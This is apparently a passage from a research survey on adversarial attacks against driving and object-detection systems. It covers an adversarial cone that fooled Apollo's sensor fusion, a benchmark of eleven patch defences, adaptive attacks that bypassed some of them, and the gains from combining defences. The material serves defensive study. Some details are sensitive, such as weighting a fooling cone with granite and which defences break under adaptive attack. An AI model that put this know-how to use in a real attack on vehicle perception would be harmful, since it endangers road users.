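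Cao and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, with the car travelling at 30 km/h. The car hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. A hollow cone would do little damage, but an attacker could fill it with something heavy such as granite.

This refutes the claim that fusion is safe because nobody can fool both sensors. Fusion still has some use, since the attacker needed full knowledge of both networks and an object in the car's path. The researchers tested only systems that combine the two outputs by fixed rules, not ones that combine them inside a neural network. They suggest adding radar or more viewpoints, but note that an altered shape may affect radar too.

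### One test for eleven defences

Designers of defences usually choose their own patches, detectors and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted these into photographs from INRIA and COCO to produce 94,000 images. The attacks had full access to the detectors. Most of the tests use hiding attacks on people, though the benchmark also includes appearing attacks.

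The researchers measured average precision for people, attack success rate, time per image and how accurately each defence located the patch. The table gives the average precision for the nine defences without a proof. The last column shows the worst result across all combinations of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
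| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| Gradient smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% |

NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that differ from ordinary images. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes a detector can report, and Zmask looks for unusually strong signals inside the network. DIFFender may have done badly because its designers built it for classification and face recognition.

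The mean scores of the leading three are too close to rank them, but NutNet had the best worst-case result. It was also much faster, taking about 71 milliseconds per image compared with 459 for NAPGuard and about 30 seconds for PAD. Segment and Complete was the fastest, at about 44 milliseconds. No defence was best everywhere. On YOLOv7, NutNet lowered average precision under attack from 65.1% to 63.7%.

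NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. A defence can disrupt a patch by covering part of it, so Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by average precision for the attacked object. Larger patches were easier to locate, but average precision for people was lower with them, probably because removing a larger patch also removes more of the person.

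Location scores also depend on how researchers average them. If a defence perfectly marks a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and misses a 100-pixel patch in another, pooling the pixels gives a score of 99%, while averaging the two images' scores gives 50%.

**Printed patches.** Zheng and colleagues also took 540 frames of 30 types of printed patch at 3, 6 and 9 m, under five light levels and from different angles. The defences did worst when the patch faced within 30° of the camera. The researchers conclude that defences which do well digitally generally do well physically too, but PAD is a major exception. It fell behind many of the others because it often misidentified people as patches, an error similar to blacking out buildings in driving images.

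**Adaptive attacks.** PAD, Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender were relatively robust to attackers who knew the defence, while gradient smoothing was easier to bypass, as was Segment and Complete. This contradicts the test by Segment and Complete's designers, in which an adaptive attack lowered its performance by only one percentage point more than a non-adaptive attack.

Zheng and colleagues' explanations for the resistance of Jedi and Zmask are more reassuring than those for PAD and DIFFender. They attribute Jedi's and Zmask's resistance to a constraint that limits any attacker, since removing high entropy or strong internal signals also weakens the patch. They attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of computing gradients through its large segmentation model, and DIFFender's to its random noise. A better approximation might overcome both, as happened with digital watermarking.

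The certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker did worse than several uncertified ones. Against a strong attack on YOLOv3 with one patch per image, their average precision was 68.5% and 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. With two patches, each certified defence lost less than half a percentage point, while NutNet lost 3.4. These figures cover only one attack, so they don't measure the main benefit of a certificate, which is a guarantee against any attack within its assumptions.

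### Why natural-looking patches are hard to stop

Most of the defences did little to reduce the effect of patches that look like dogs or cartoons. Researchers had commonly attributed this to fine detail, reasoning that sharp changes make noise-like patches stand out, while the detail in a natural-looking patch resembles its surroundings.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between noise-like and natural-looking patches. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. The noise-like patches were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were farther away. A defence trained on noise-like patches may therefore miss a patch that resembles a dog.

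To test this, they used their own, more varied images to retrain three defences. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.1 points. The gain was 6 to 14 points on the natural-looking patches and averaged 29 points on two attacks left out of the training. This supports the explanation, but the training included natural-looking patches, and training on them would help regardless of why they were difficult.

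Natural-looking patches are also weaker attacks, so a defence has less lost precision to recover. The table gives the detectors' average precision before and after three defences. T-SEA produces noise-like patches, while GNAP and DM-NAP use image generators to make natural-looking ones.

| Patch | No defence | Segment and Complete | PAD | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
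| GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 74.0% |

PAD improved precision by 37 points against T-SEA and only 10 against GNAP, but people were still easier to detect in the GNAP images. If precision without any patch were 95%, PAD would have recovered 63% of the precision lost to T-SEA, 45% of that lost to GNAP and 56% of that lost to DM-NAP. Natural-looking patches would still be harder to remove, but the difference would be much smaller than in the raw gains.

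### The stages side by side

The next table combines these results with those of the three preceding sections. Its ranges come from different tests, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | Pre-processing | In-processing (training) | Certified | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender must know | How patches differ from ordinary images | Which attacks to train on | The largest size and number of patches | Rules about the object, or how it normally moves |
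| Retraining the main network | No | Yes | Optional for PatchCleanser; some others need a special network | No, but the checking models need training |
| Cost on clean images | 0 to 5 points for the better methods | 0 to 6 points | Under 1 point for PatchCleanser; much more for band voting | About 1 point for KEMLP; up to 5% false alarms for PercepGuard |
| Time in use | 0.04 to 30 s per image | Almost none, but up to two days of training on eight graphics cards | 0.04 to 4.7 s per image | KEMLP runs extra models; PercepGuard needs several frames |
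| Strength of evidence | Many digital tests and some photographs, but adaptive attacks broke several methods | Adaptive digital tests and a few videos of real clothing | Proofs, with mostly digital tests | KEMLP: probably 40 signs, no full adaptive test. PercepGuard: 45 physical attacks, some adaptive |
| Attack forms not covered | Light, whole garments and altered shapes | Forms left out of training, such as light | Garments, larger patches and changes outside the patch | KEMLP: objects without fixed features. PercepGuard: hiding attacks |

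An owner who can't retrain the network has to choose from the first, third and fourth columns. Of these, only an output check can work largely regardless of the attack's form, because it doesn't rely on finding a patch. The shortage of research on post-processing therefore matters, especially for attacks with light.

### Combining stages

Gürel and colleagues added KEMLP to classifiers trained on attacked images. Against stickers, KEMLP combined with training on small rectangles was more accurate than either defence alone. Training on very large changes (ε = 32) reduced a classifier's accuracy on clean signs of all twelve types to 74.7%, and adding KEMLP raised it to 91.5%.

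The benefit depended on the attack. Under faint changes of up to 8 steps, KEMLP was 71.8% accurate with the ordinary classifier and 68.0% with the one trained on small rectangles. A second defence can therefore make the first slightly less effective against an attack the second wasn't designed for.

Cao and colleagues had less success when they added other defences to sensor fusion. Their attack's success rate fell only to 66% with input smoothing, 69% with the camera network retrained on adversarial objects, and 95% with a short form of adversarial training. The attacker did not adapt to these defences, so the true protection may be weaker.

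Combining two independent checks that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time would increase the false alarm rate to 9.75% if either could stop the car. Requiring both to agree would reduce the rate to 0.25%, but an attacker would then have to evade only one of them.
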